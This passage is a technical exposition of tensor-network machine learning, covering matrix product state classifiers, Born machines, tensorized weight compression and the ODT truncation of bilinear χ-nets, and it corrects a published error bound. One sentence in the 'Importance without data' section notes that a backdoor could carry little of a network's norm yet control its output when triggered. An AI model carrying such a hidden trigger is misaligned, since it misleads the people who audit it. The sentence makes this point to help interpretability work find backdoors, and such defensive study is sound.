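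Stoudenmire and Schwab trained the chain by sweeping back and forth along it, updating two neighbouring cores at a time. They contracted the two cores into one merged core B, which also held the digit index, and adjusted B by gradient descent on the squared error of the scores. They then arranged B as a matrix with 2m rows and 20m columns and split it back into two cores by singular value decomposition (SVD). The rank of this matrix can be as high as 2m, so they kept at most the m largest singular values. The split also moved the digit index to the core that would be part of the next pair.

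Merging two cores allows the bond between them to grow or shrink, so each bond can get the size that the data require. Two or three sweeps were enough. The test error fell quickly as the maximum bond dimension rose:

| Bond dimension | Weights (at most) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 41,000 | about 5% |
| **20** | 162,000 | 2% |
| **120** | 5.8 million | 0.97% |

With bond dimension 120, the training error was 0.05%. Every step used all the training images, and the amount of computation grew with the cube of the bond dimension. Stoudenmire and Schwab also tried stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small sample of the images at each step, but could not match this accuracy.

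### The canonical form of a chain

Keeping the largest singular values gives the best approximation to B, but not necessarily to W, which is what we want to approximate. Let P be the matrix we get by contracting the cores to the left of B, with one column for each value of the bond index, and let Q be the same for the cores to the right. B's own pixel indices pass through unchanged, so we can leave them out. An error E in B then causes an error PEQᵀ in W, and P and Q may magnify some parts of E far more than others.

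For example, take P = diag(1, 10), B = diag(3, 1) and Q = I, so that W = diag(3, 10). Truncating B to rank 1 drops the 1, which causes an error of 10 in W, whereas dropping the 3 would have caused an error of only 3. We can use the gauge freedom to move the factor of 10 from P into B, which gives P = I and B = diag(3, 10). Truncating the SVD of B to rank 1 then drops the 3, and the error in W is 3.

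In general, the errors in B and W are equal if P and Q have orthonormal columns, because then ‖PEQᵀ‖ = ‖E‖. One can always arrange this. Starting from the left end, stack the two matrices of the first core on top of each other and factor the result as UR, where UᵀU = I. Keep U as the new core, multiply R into the next core, and continue until B. Then do the same from the right end. W stays the same throughout, and every core to the left of B now satisfies

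Σ_s A_k[s]ᵀ A_k[s] = I.

P then has orthonormal columns because its Gram matrix is the identity. On a chain, the Gram recursion is G_k = Σ_s A_k[s]ᵀ G_(k−1) A_k[s], starting from G_0 = 1. If G_(k−1) is the identity, the condition on the core makes G_k the identity too.

This gauge, with each bond's directions ordered by singular value, is the canonical form of the chain. The singular values at a bond depend only on W, because they are the singular values of the matricisation of W that separates the pixels on either side of the bond. Dropping the smallest ones gives a squared error equal to the sum of their squares, which is the minimum for a bond of that size.

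This guarantee applies to one bond at a time. If we truncate all the bonds in turn, the total error may be up to √(N−1) times that of the best chain with the same bond dimensions, or about 14 times for 196 pixels. In practice, the error is often much closer to that of the best chain.

Another advantage of the chain over a bilinear stack is that its bound on score error doesn't depend on the input. Every pixel vector has length 1, so their product does too, and an error E in W changes any image's score by at most ‖E‖. For a stack, the bound grows with the size of the input. However, ‖E‖ doesn't directly measure error on the task. For black-and-white images, ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared score errors over all 2^196 possible images, almost all of which look like noise.

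### Exponential Machines

In *Exponential Machines*, Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets (2016) independently proposed a similar model that represents each input x_k by the vector (1, x_k). Each term in the product over all d inputs contains either 1 or x_k from each input, so W has one coefficient for every subset of the inputs. With three inputs, the eight terms are 1, x1, x2, x3, x1x2, x1x3, x2x3 and x1x2x3. They were interested in data such as text, where "not" and "like" together mean something that neither means alone.

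A linear function needs a bond dimension of only 2, because

[[1, w1x1], [0, 1]] · [[1, w2x2], [0, 1]] = [[1, w1x1 + w2x2], [0, 1]],

and each further matrix adds its own term to the upper right corner. By contrast, (1 + x1)(1 + x2)…(1 + xd) contains all 2^d terms but needs a bond dimension of only 1. The bond dimension therefore measures neither the degree nor the number of terms. It limits how strongly the coefficients on one side of a bond can depend on those on the other.

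Training was sensitive to the initialization and the optimizer. With random initial cores, it made no progress on a dataset with 160 inputs, possibly because a product of 160 random matrices tends to vanish or explode. Novikov and colleagues avoided this by starting from a trained linear model. They also replaced ordinary gradient descent on the cores, which failed altogether on a synthetic task, with steps on the whole tensor, truncating the bonds after each step.

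That task had 30 inputs of 1 or −1, and the answer depended on twenty products of six inputs each. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Logistic regression scored 0.50, which is chance, as expected when no single input is correlated with the answer. A chain with bond dimension 16 scored 0.96. A sixth-order factorization machine, which stores the coefficients as a CP decomposition, matched that score and trained somewhat faster. On film recommendations, the chain scored 0.784 and logistic regression 0.782, so the ability to learn high-order interactions helped little on this real dataset.

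### Born machines

A chain can also represent a probability distribution. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, let a chain assign a number Ψ(v), called an amplitude, to each string v of N bits, and set

P(v) = Ψ(v)²/Z, where Z = Σ_v Ψ(v)².

Researchers call such a model a Born machine, after Max Born's rule that the probability of a quantum measurement outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Squaring ensures no probability is negative.

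Z is intractable for many generative models because it is a sum over 2^N strings. Here Z is the squared norm of the tensor Ψ, which the Gram recursion computes in N steps. In canonical form the recursion is unnecessary, since Z equals the squared norm of the one core that isn't orthogonal.

The same property makes sampling direct. With the non-orthogonal core at the right end, the probability that the last bit is 1 is ‖A_N[1]‖²/Z, where A_N[1] is the column of that core for the value 1. After the last bit is drawn, its column is multiplied by the matrices of the neighbouring core to get the probabilities for the next bit, and so on to the left end. Each sample is independent and follows the model's distribution exactly. Sampling from a Boltzmann machine, an older generative model, instead requires a long random walk that repeatedly changes bits.

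For two bits, a chain with a bond dimension of 2 can set Ψ to 1 for 00 and 11 and to 0 for 01 and 10, which makes the bits random but always equal. A chain with a bond dimension of 1 can't do this, because its Ψ(v) is a product of one factor per bit, which makes the bits independent.

Han and colleagues first tested the model on the 30 four-by-four images that consist only of complete bars or only of complete stripes. It learned their distribution almost exactly, and all of the million samples it generated were among the 30 images. It could memorise about as many random patterns as its bond dimension. This makes sense because a single pattern needs a bond dimension of 1, and adding patterns adds their bond dimensions.

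Handwritten digits were much harder. The researchers trained a chain with bond dimension up to 800 on 1,000 images. The average −ln P over those images was 16.8, compared with 6.9 for a model that memorised them perfectly. Many samples were not recognisable as digits, although they had blank margins and pen-like strokes. The chain was better at filling in missing parts of images. When 12 columns of pixels were removed from a training image, the reconstruction was almost identical to the original. Missing rows were harder to restore, and one "1" was reconstructed as a "7".

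The difference between rows and columns comes from the order of the chain. Han and colleagues laid the 28-by-28 images out row by row, so horizontal neighbours are adjacent in the chain and vertical neighbours are 28 places apart. Any dependence between two rows has to pass through all the bonds in between. The digit classifier worked with a much smaller bond dimension. Han and colleagues attribute this to local features being enough to tell digits apart.

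### How chains differ from stacks of bilinear layers

In a chain, each pixel has its own leg and enters every product exactly once. An Exponential Machine can compute x1x2 but not x1², whereas a bilinear stack can compute both. But a chain over 196 inputs can multiply all of them together, while a three-layer bilinear stack can multiply at most eight.

Nie (2025), in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, argues that earlier tensor networks worked only on simple tasks partly because they lacked higher powers of each pixel value. This is not very convincing, because a longer vector for each pixel, such as (1, x, x²), restores the powers, and for black-and-white pixels x² equals x anyway. Nie even uses such vectors to prove that polynomial networks can be rewritten as tensor networks of the earlier kind. Nie's other reason, the amount of computation required, is stronger. Each pixel in a chain needs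 its own core, and limited memory has typically kept the bond dimension at 64 or below. A bilinear stack reuses one core across a whole level of the tree, so its bonds can be much wider.

However, separate cores are also why the canonical form works so neatly. Cutting one bond divides the chain into two parts that share no weights, and one can change the gauge at that bond without affecting any other. In a bilinear stack, every bond below the root has copies elsewhere in the tree, so changing the gauge at one bond also changes it at every copy.

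Bilinear stacks are easier to train than Born machines because ordinary stochastic gradient descent works on them. Training Born machines remains a problem. *Initialization and training of matrix product state probabilistic models* (2025) reports that standard gradient descent failed to reach the best solution from a randomly initialised matrix product state, and recommends a better starting point or a different descent method.

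A chain in canonical form gives an exact measure of how strongly the tensor links the two sides of each bond. Stoudenmire and Schwab describe the part of the classifier on either side of the central core as a set of m learned features, which the central core combines into scores. But each feature is a function of all the pixels on its side, with up to 2^98 coefficients when the bond is in the middle, so it cannot be displayed directly as an image, unlike an eigenfeature of a first bilinear layer, which has one number per pixel.

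The size of a bond can also reflect the order in which the pixels were arranged rather than the image content at that place. In Han and colleagues' model, the bonds were small in the blank rows at the top and bottom but large at the left and right edges, where the pixels are also blank. The edge bonds were large because they carried information from one row to the next.

Squaring the amplitudes adds another ambiguity because it discards their signs. The tables [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and [[1, 1], [1, −1]] both make all four two-bit strings equally likely, but the first needs a bond dimension of 1 and the second needs 2. Han and colleagues suspect that training produces such unnecessary signs, which would make the bond dimensions larger than the distribution requires.

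### Why chains stayed on small images

Stoudenmire and Schwab's error of 0.97% on MNIST was good for such an unusual model. A two-layer ReLU network that Novikov and others used as a baseline in 2015 had an error of 1.9%. But MNIST is an easy task, and a chain is poorly suited to images because it represents a two-dimensional pattern with a one-dimensional sequence of bonds. Stoudenmire and Schwab suggested using two-dimensional grids of cores instead, as did Han and colleagues. However, grids have loops, which make exact contraction intractable and eliminate the convenient canonical form.

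Later models had lower error rates, but they were not tested on much harder data. *Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators* (Žunkovič, 2022) reports an error of 0.49% on MNIST and 8.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The review *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026) finds that researchers still mostly test tensor-network classifiers on these two datasets. It concludes that their practical potential will remain unclear until there are more results on large modern benchmarks.

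### Compressing the weights of ordinary networks

Tensor networks had more success as a compact way to store weight matrices. Novikov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2015), in *Tensorizing Neural Networks*, compressed the largest matrix of VGG-16, an image classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The matrix has 4,096 rows and 25,088 columns. They factored the row count as 4·4·4·4·4·4 and the column count as 2·7·8·8·7·4, so that six small indices replaced each large one. They then paired the indices and represented the resulting order-6 tensor as a chain of six cores. With a bond dimension of 2, the cores have

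16 + 112 + 128 + 128 + 112 + 32 = 528

numbers in total, instead of 103 million.

The team trained these cores directly, along with the two layers that follow, and left the convolutional layers fixed. The error below is the share of images for which the correct class was not among the network's five best guesses:

| First large layer | Numbers stored | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| **Full matrix** | 103 million | 11.2% |
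| **Chain, bond dimension 4** | 2,016 | 11.2% |
| **Chain, bond dimension 2** | 528 | 11.5% |
| **Chain, bond dimension 1** | 144 | 12.8% |
| **Matrix of rank 50** | 1.5 million | 14.9% |
| **Matrix of rank 5** | 146,000 | 53.9% |

The chain did far better than a low-rank matrix with many more parameters. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, explain that the bond dimension is not directly related to the matrix's rank. For example, the identity matrix has full rank but a bond dimension of 1. A chain can pass on all directions of its input, whereas a low-rank layer passes on only a few.

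The reported 194,622-fold reduction applies to one matrix. The whole network shrank only 3.9 times. Compressing the second large layer as well raised this to 7.4 times, but also raised the top-5 error to 12.3%. The compressed matrix did almost as well with 144 numbers as the original did with 103 million, which also suggests that the original was highly redundant, at least once the following layers had been retrained. *Ultimate tensorization* (2016) extended the method to convolutional layers and made a whole network 82 times smaller, but lost 1% in accuracy.

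Compression did not always save much time. On an ordinary processor, the chain with bond dimension 4 cut the layer's running time from 16.1 to 1.2 milliseconds for a single image, but only from 97.2 to 94.7 milliseconds for a batch of 100. The gap between theoretical memory savings and actual speedup is still a concern for tensor methods in 2026, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* proposes a measure for it.

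This kind of compressed layer is still linear, and the network's nonlinearity still comes from ReLU. The tensor network describes how the weights are stored, not which inputs the network multiplies together. Compression results therefore don't show that the whole network's function has a compact tensor form.

### Where tensor-network models stand now

Hamreras and colleagues acknowledge that mainstream deep learning still makes little use of tensorised layers. They argue that the bonds inside such a layer carry features, which researchers could study as they now study the values passed between layers. They rewrite the chain of tensors as a series of sparse linear layers connected by the bonds. But the chain can be rewritten as several such series, and the gauge freedom at each bond makes the features there arbitrary. The canonical form would fix the gauge, up to signs and ties between singular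 values, but it would rank the directions by their contribution to the weight matrix, and the ReLU that follows may make some of the largest irrelevant.

Nie's *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, comes closest to joining the earlier models to stacked bilinear layers. Each of its blocks computes

x + B((A_1x) ⊙ (A_2x)),

which is a bilinear layer with a skip connection. A_1 and A_2 each combine a convolution, which mixes nearby positions in the image, with a linear map that mixes channels, in opposite orders. The models have 34 to 56 blocks and between 7 and 36 million weights. Nie tested them on ImageNet, as well as on recommendation and physics problems, and reports better results than earlier polynomial networks and performance comparable to that of leading conventional designs. This is a far harder test than MNIST, and the network passed it by giving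 up both the chain and the separate leg for each pixel.

Nie states that L blocks compute a polynomial whose terms all have degree 2^L. With the skip connections, this is true only if the input includes a constant. A more practical obstacle to analysis is Nie's optional layer normalisation, which improves performance and speeds up training but makes the function no longer a polynomial. Even without normalisation, 34 blocks give a maximum degree of about 17 billion. Nie hopes that the architecture will encourage work on interpretability.

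The canonical form is the most useful idea to carry over from chain tensor networks to the analysis of bilinear stacks. Applying it to a stack requires finding a single gauge that works for every copy of a bond.

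## Which directions between layers matter most to the whole network?

Dooms and colleagues found a way to choose one gauge for every copy of a bond in a bilinear stack. Their algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), puts the stack into a canonical form like that of a chain. It then ranks the directions at each bond by their share of the whole tensor's norm and removes the lowest-ranked ones. They developed it for an architecture they call the χ-net, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable network".

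A χ-net is a stack of L bilinear layers of width h between two matrices. The embedding matrix turns the input, including its constant 1, into h numbers, and the unembedding matrix turns the last layer's output into scores. The network has L + 1 different bonds, one below each layer and one above the last. When the stack unfolds into a tree, the top bond appears once, the next one down twice, the next four times, and so on down to the bond just above the embedding, which appears 2^L times. The tree therefore has 2^(L+1) − 1 of these bonds, or 15 for three layers.

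### The three steps

Orthogonalisation runs from the input to the output. A layer's core can be written as a matrix with h rows, one per output, and h² columns, one per pair of inputs. The RQ decomposition factors this matrix as TQ, where T is a square h-by-h matrix and the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. (T is usually called R, but R is already a weight matrix here.) Q becomes the layer's new core, and T moves into the next layer. That layer multiplies two copies of its input, so it absorbs T once for each copy. The polynomial doesn't change. The embedding goes through the same step before the first layer, and the unembedding absorbs the last T.

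Diagonalisation runs back from the output to the input. If U is the unembedding after the first step, the Gram matrix at the top bond is UᵀU. Each lower bond gets its Gram matrix from the one above:

(G_i)_jj' = Σ_kk'm F_kjm (G_(i+1))_kk' F_k'j'm,

where F is the orthonormal core between the two bonds. This contracts the network with a copy of itself everywhere except at one bond. The Gram recursion used earlier for norms runs upwards and compares what the layers compute, whereas this one runs downwards and measures what the rest of the network does with each direction. The branch attached to the index m needs no computation, because its orthonormal cores cancel against their copies.

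Each eigenvector of G_i is a direction at the bond. Its eigenvalue is how much the squared norm of the whole tensor would fall if we removed that direction from one copy of the bond. At every bond, the eigenvalues sum to the squared norm of the whole tensor.

Truncation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and rewrites the neighbouring cores in terms of them.

For example, let the first layer compute h1 = 10x1² and h2 = x2², and let the second compute

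y = 0.001h1² + h2² = 0.1x1⁴ + x2⁴.

The first core's singular values are 10 and 1, so an SVD of that layer alone ranks h1 first. ODT moves the factor of 10 into the second layer, where it counts twice and turns 0.001 into 0.001 · 10 · 10 = 0.1. The Gram matrix at the bond is diag(0.01, 1), so h2 is a hundred times as important as h1. Dropping h1 removes 1% of the squared norm, and dropping h2 removes 99%.

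### Why one bond per layer is enough

The tree contains several copies of each bond below the top, and these stay identical only if they all use the same projection. Symmetrising the layers makes this possible, because otherwise the left and right inputs of a core can have different Gram matrices. For example, a layer that computes x1x2 with x1 on the left and x2 on the right has Gram matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). Keeping one direction on each side would lose nothing, but the two sides would need different projections. After symmetrisation, both Gram matrices are diag(¼, ¼), which correctly shows that the layer depends on both inputs.

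When the two inputs of a symmetrised core have the same Gram matrix, all the bonds one level down also share a Gram matrix, and so on to the leaves. One eigendecomposition per level therefore covers all the copies.

A tutorial by CompInterp, the project behind χ-nets, concludes that the SVD at a single copy is enough to find the best decomposition of the whole network. This is true if only that copy is truncated. When all the copies are truncated together, their errors interact, so another projection may do slightly better.

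### Origins and cost

ODT derives from the hierarchical SVD, which *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (Grasedyck, 2009) developed for tensors of any order. For a matrix, the hierarchical SVD reduces to the ordinary SVD. *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (Grasedyck and Löbbert, 2017) describes the same sequence of steps as ODT, which orthogonalises from the leaves up, computes Gram matrices from the root down, and truncates their eigenvectors. In a general tree every core is different, so the computation grows with the number of leaves. A ten-layer χ-net unfolds into a tree with 1,023 bilinear cores, but ODT has to process only ten because the cores within each layer are identical.

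Computing the RQ decomposition of an h-by-h² matrix, absorbing T into the next core, and computing a Gram matrix each take on the order of h⁴ operations. The eigendecomposition takes on the order of h³, so the total for L layers is on the order of L·h⁴.

Memory is a bigger problem for wide networks, as Dooms and colleagues acknowledge, because a full core has h³ entries. At width 256 that is 17 million numbers, or 67 megabytes at four bytes each. At width 4,096 it is 69 billion numbers, or 275 gigabytes.

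These costs aren't inherent in the method, because the canonical form can keep the factors L, R and D. To orthogonalise a layer, compute the Gram matrix S of its outputs with one step of the Gram recursion, starting from the identity. Then factor S as TTᵀ, replace D by T⁻¹D, and multiply the next layer's L and R by T. On the way down, let M = DᵀGD, where G is the Gram matrix above the layer. The one below is then

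¼[Lᵀ(M ⊙ RRᵀ)L + Lᵀ(M ⊙ RLᵀ)R + Rᵀ(M ⊙ LRᵀ)L + Rᵀ(M ⊙ LLᵀ)R].

With about h hidden units, this takes on the order of h³ operations and h² memory per layer. S contains the squares of the core's singular values, so rounding errors can swamp directions whose singular values are very small. T is invertible only if the layer's outputs are linearly independent, so redundant outputs have to be removed first.

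### How large can the error be?

Truncating one copy of a bond causes a squared error equal to the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. To bound the error from truncating all the copies, let χ be the original tensor, let y be the tensor after some of the truncations, and let π be the projection for the next one. Then

χ − πy = (χ − πχ) + π(χ − y).

The two parts on the right are perpendicular, and a projection never makes a tensor longer, so

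‖χ − πy‖² ≤ ‖χ − πχ‖² + ‖χ − y‖².

Each truncation therefore adds at most as much squared error as it would cause by itself. This argument requires truncating from the root down, so that the cores below each bond are still orthonormal when we truncate it. The resulting network is the same one we would get by truncating all the bonds at once.

Let δ1 be the sum of the discarded eigenvalues at the bond above the embedding, δ2 the sum at the next bond, and so on. For a three-layer network, adding up all 15 bonds gives

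‖χ − χ′‖² ≤ 8δ1 + 4δ2 + 2δ3 + δ4.

The same truncation can cause up to eight times as much squared error at the input as at the output, because the network contains eight copies of the input bond. To keep the relative error below ε, it is enough to discard at most a fraction ε²/15 of the eigenvalue total at each bond. For L layers, the fraction is ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1). *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018) states this standard condition for general trees.

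The bound is often larger than the actual error. In the small example, dropping h1 gives a bound of 0.02 because the bond has two copies, but the actual squared error is 0.01 because dropping h1 from either copy removes the same term.

The bound also implies that, for three layers, the error is at most √15 (about 3.9) times the smallest error possible with the same bond dimensions. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) gives a slightly smaller factor of √(2d − 3) for a balanced tree with d leaves, which is √13 for eight leaves. The χ-net's bound has two more terms because its root has an output index, which adds a bond above the root and requires the root's two input bonds to be truncated separately.

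For ten layers the factor is about 45. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a list of open questions from a workshop, reports no known polynomial-time algorithm with a generally better guarantee for any tree decomposition. These guarantees cover the worst case over all tensors, so results for a trained network may be much better.

Taking the projections from an SVD keeps the constants in the error bound from growing over the levels, because earlier truncations can't increase the error bound for a later one. *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2026) analyses truncation with projections that are only close to optimal. The constants in its general bound grow from 1.4 to about 20 over the levels of a tree with eight leaves.

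### A mistake in the published condition

Dooms and colleagues print a different condition for the same guarantee:

‖G_i‖² − ‖G′_i‖² ≤ ε²‖G_i‖²/(2^(L+1) − 1),

where G′_i is the truncated Gram matrix and ‖G_i‖² is the sum of its squared entries. That sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, whereas the proof needs the sum of the eigenvalues themselves. The mistake probably comes from the paper's description of the eigenvalues of G_i as singular values of the network. As Grasedyck and Löbbert note, the singular values are their square roots.

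Squaring the eigenvalues makes a long tail of small ones look negligible. Consider a three-layer network that computes

y = x1² + x2² + … + x14².

The first two layers only pass on the 14 inputs, multiplying each by the constant, and the last layer squares them. Each term has two ordinary inputs and six constants at its eight leaves, so the constant accounts for ¾ of the eigenvalue total at the bottom bond and each input for 1/56. If we keep only the constant at that bond, the discarded eigenvalues make up 25% of the total but only 0.8% of the sum of squares. The printed condition would therefore guarantee a relative error of at most 34%, but the truncated network outputs zero for every input, which is an error of 100%.

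The correction replaces the squared norms with the traces of G_i and G′_i. The ranking within each bond stays the same because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. The measured accuracies after truncation don't depend on the bound.

The paper makes a smaller error in saying that the truncated network still has orthonormal cores. Grasedyck and Löbbert point out that truncation generally destroys this property. For instance, removing x1 from the orthonormal core for (x1² + x2²)/√2 leaves x2²/√2, whose norm is no longer 1. Orthogonalising the network again restores orthonormality.

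### The house-number experiment

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on their three-layer classifier of width 256, which they had trained on greyscale images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits that is harder than MNIST. The classifier reached about 85% accuracy on the test images.

Removing about 70% of the bond dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly. The loss changed less regularly, with a dip at about 90%. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the network may have a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, so that removing part of the tail unbalances the network but removing all of it helps.

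Part of the 70% follows from the network having only ten output scores, and the rest is a finding about the trained weights. With ten outputs, the Gram matrix at the top bond has rank at most 10, so at least 246 of that bond's 256 directions have no effect. If the 70% counts all four bonds together, these 246 make up 24% of all directions.

The table compares ODT with an SVD of each layer by itself. The effective dimension measures how many directions share most of the weight:

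| Bond | Copies in the tree | Effective dimension, separate SVDs | Effective dimension, ODT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedding to layer 1** | 8 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| **Layer 1 to layer 2** | 4 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| **Layer 2 to layer 3** | 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| **Layer 3 to scores** | 1 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Low-rank structure appears only when the calculation includes what later layers do with each direction, not when each layer is analysed by itself. This is the main argument for analysing the network as a whole.

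However, the size of the gap is uncertain because the paper gives no formula for the effective dimension. A common choice is (Σs)²/Σs², which equals n for n equal values and 1 if only one value is nonzero. The result depends on whether s stands for the singular values or their squares, the Gram eigenvalues. If the singular values are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the effective dimension is 3 when computed from them and about 1.7 when computed from their squares. If the table uses eigenvalues for ODT and singular values for the separate SVDs, it exaggerates the difference. The accuracy after truncation doesn't depend on this choice.

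Removing 70% of the dimensions also doesn't automatically make the network smaller. If the cuts were spread evenly, each bond would keep about 77 dimensions, and a full core would have 77³, or about 457,000, entries. The original layer stores only about 197,000 weights in L, R and D. Saving memory requires applying the projections to these factors instead, which leaves about 59,000 weights per layer.

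The training method may also have encouraged the low rank. Training added Gaussian noise to the images and used weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and so tends to remove directions the task doesn't need. The comparison runs varied only the depth, so they don't show how much these choices contributed.

### A nearly quadratic network

The first two layers are nearly linear because about 90% of their norm is in interactions with the constant. This explains the very small effective dimensions at the two lowest bonds. Without the constant, Dooms and colleagues find an effective dimension of about 14 at every layer, which they think reflects the complexity of the dataset.

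The sum of 14 squares shows how the constant produces such numbers. Applied to Gram eigenvalues, the formula above gives that network effective dimensions of 1.8, 3.7 and 14 at its three lower bonds, close to the trained network's 2.1, 3.3 and 13.3. Singular values would give 7.5, 11.2 and 14, which fits much worse, so the ODT column probably uses eigenvalues.

This agreement means that a quadratic function of about 14 features could explain the ODT results at these bonds, though it doesn't prove that the trained network is quadratic. The values of 2.1 and 3.3 therefore don't mean that only two or three features matter. The constant gets most of the norm at these bonds because a low-degree term in a tree with eight leaves must have constants at most of them.

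The accuracies by depth point the same way:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **χ-net** | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| **ReLU network** | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A linear model reaches only 23% accuracy, probably because house numbers can be lighter or darker than their background, and reversing the contrast reverses a linear model's response. A single bilinear layer solves most of this problem, and two more layers add only 1.6 percentage points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well ODT would work on a network that relies heavily on products computed in several successive layers. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with such interactions to be harder to interpret.

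The table also contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that χ-nets have the same accuracy as their baselines. The ReLU networks are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate at every depth, and the χ-nets make 12% to 16% more mistakes. A χ-net needs four layers to match a ReLU network with two. The appendix more cautiously describes the accuracies as nearly equal, while Dooms and colleagues titled their slides "Deep interpretability without compromise". The loss of accuracy is modest, but it may grow when data are scarce, because CompInterp reports that ReLU networks continue to improve over many passes through the same data after χ-nets have stopped.

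### Importance without data

ODT measures importance by the norm of the tensor, which weights every entry equally. In the setting that Grelier and colleagues study, each leaf of the tree receives a different input variable, the variables are independent, and the functions applied to them are orthonormal. Under these conditions, the squared norm of the tensor equals the average squared output, so the truncation bound also bounds the average error.

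This doesn't carry over to a χ-net, where all the leaves receive the same input. For example, in a three-layer network with a single input x that follows a standard normal distribution, the constant 1 and the term x⁸ each have a squared norm of 1. ODT would therefore rank them equally, even though the average of (x⁸)² is about 2 million and the average of 1² is 1.

Weighting the input directions by their second moments, the averages of the products x_i x_j, would partly account for the data. The squared norm would then be the average squared output if each leaf received a different random image. In the real network all eight leaves receive the same image, so the real average requires the averages of products of 16 pixels, which are far too numerous to compute directly. The CompInterp tutorial suggests attaching the dataset to the network as another linear layer, which maps a training example's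 index to its input. Dooms and colleagues list using the data in the decomposition as ongoing work.

A similar mismatch occurs at the output. Adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change the softmax output, but the tensor norm includes that amount in full. ODT could therefore keep bond dimensions for a function that never affects a prediction. Subtracting the average of the unembedding's ten rows from each row before running ODT would fix this problem. Bounding the loss is harder, and Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work.

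The analysis ignores the data partly by design, but a direction with a small eigenvalue may still be harmful. A backdoor could account for little of the norm and still determine the output when its trigger appears, so anyone searching for such behaviour should inspect the discarded directions as well as the retained ones.

### Work since the χ-net paper

The project's website, CompInterp (2025), announced that the team was extending its methods to convolutional networks and transformers. The tutorial reports that the modified transformers generally match the loss of ordinary ones up to the size of GPT-2, but this result doesn't show whether ODT finds low rank in them. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) cites a further work by Gauderis, Dooms and others on deep tensor models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use Gram matrices to compare trained language models, not to truncate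 them. The field is still small, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* counts only three substantive works on interpretability.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of when compressing a network improves its explanation. An explanation is worse when its description of the network's parts and connections is longer, and when those parts are harder to interpret. Rewriting the network in a shorter form therefore improves the explanation only if the reduction in length exceeds any increase in difficulty. The paper proves that compression always helps if shorter descriptions are also easier to interpret, but whether they are has to be tested for each network. It also suggests that tensor networks could make such compression practical, citing early results that include the χ-net paper. The main text has no new experiments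 with ODT.

By this standard, the SVHN result shows only a reduction in length. ODT's directions are perpendicular, so each may mix several concepts, as a single layer's eigenvectors can. Even a few directions can interact in many ways, since 14 features form 105 pairs, counting each feature paired with itself, for each output of the next layer. Dooms and colleagues found that most of these interactions were close to zero in the first two layers but not in the last, where the network does most of its multiplication.

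## Can later features be built from the eigenvectors of earlier layers?

ODT finds the important directions between layers, but those directions still interact in pairs. In a single layer, eigenvectors remove such interactions by turning the output into a weighted sum of squares. The natural next step is to repeat this at every layer, working down from the output. Pearce and colleagues hint at this by listing the decompilation of later layers as one possible source of output directions for a middle layer.

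Take a two-layer stack without biases. Let Q be the second layer's interaction matrix for some output, with eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i, so that

y = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · h)².

Each v_i · h is a combination of the first layer's outputs, so v_i can serve as an output direction for the first layer. Its interaction matrix there is Q_i = Σ_a (v_i)_a B¹_a, where B¹_a is the symmetrised coefficient matrix of output a. If Q_i has eigenvectors w_ij and eigenvalues μ_ij, then v_i · h = Σ_j μ_ij (w_ij · x)², and therefore

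y = Σ_i λ_i (Σ_j μ_ij (w_ij · x)²)².

This is exact as long as we keep all the eigenvectors. A third layer would put another sum of squares inside the innermost bracket.

In the running example, the second layer computes h1² − h2². Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the hidden features are h1 and h2 themselves. Decomposing each of them gives

y = (x1² − x2²)² − (½(x1 + x2)² − ½(x1 − x2)²)².

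The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for h1, whose matrix is diag(1, −1), and (1, 1) and (1, −1) for h2, whose matrix is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Symmetric matrices share a full set of eigenvectors only if they commute, and these two do not. Multiplying diag(1, −1) by [[0, 1], [1, 0]] gives [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], while the reverse order gives [[0, −1], [1, 0]].

### Where the recursion breaks down

Squaring the inner sum brings back the cross terms. For h1, the square is x1⁴ − 2x1²x2² + x2⁴, and the middle term multiplies the responses to two different eigenvectors. If a hidden feature has ten eigenvectors, its square contains 55 products, 45 of which pair different eigenvectors. So with two layers, unlike with one, we can't work out what a pattern contributes without knowing which other patterns are present.

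The number of patterns also grows exponentially with depth. Every eigenvector at one layer needs its own decomposition at the layer below, so keeping k eigenvectors at each step produces k^L input directions for each output:

| Eigenvectors kept per step | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **10** | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **256 (all, at width 256)** | 256 | 65,536 | 16.8 million |

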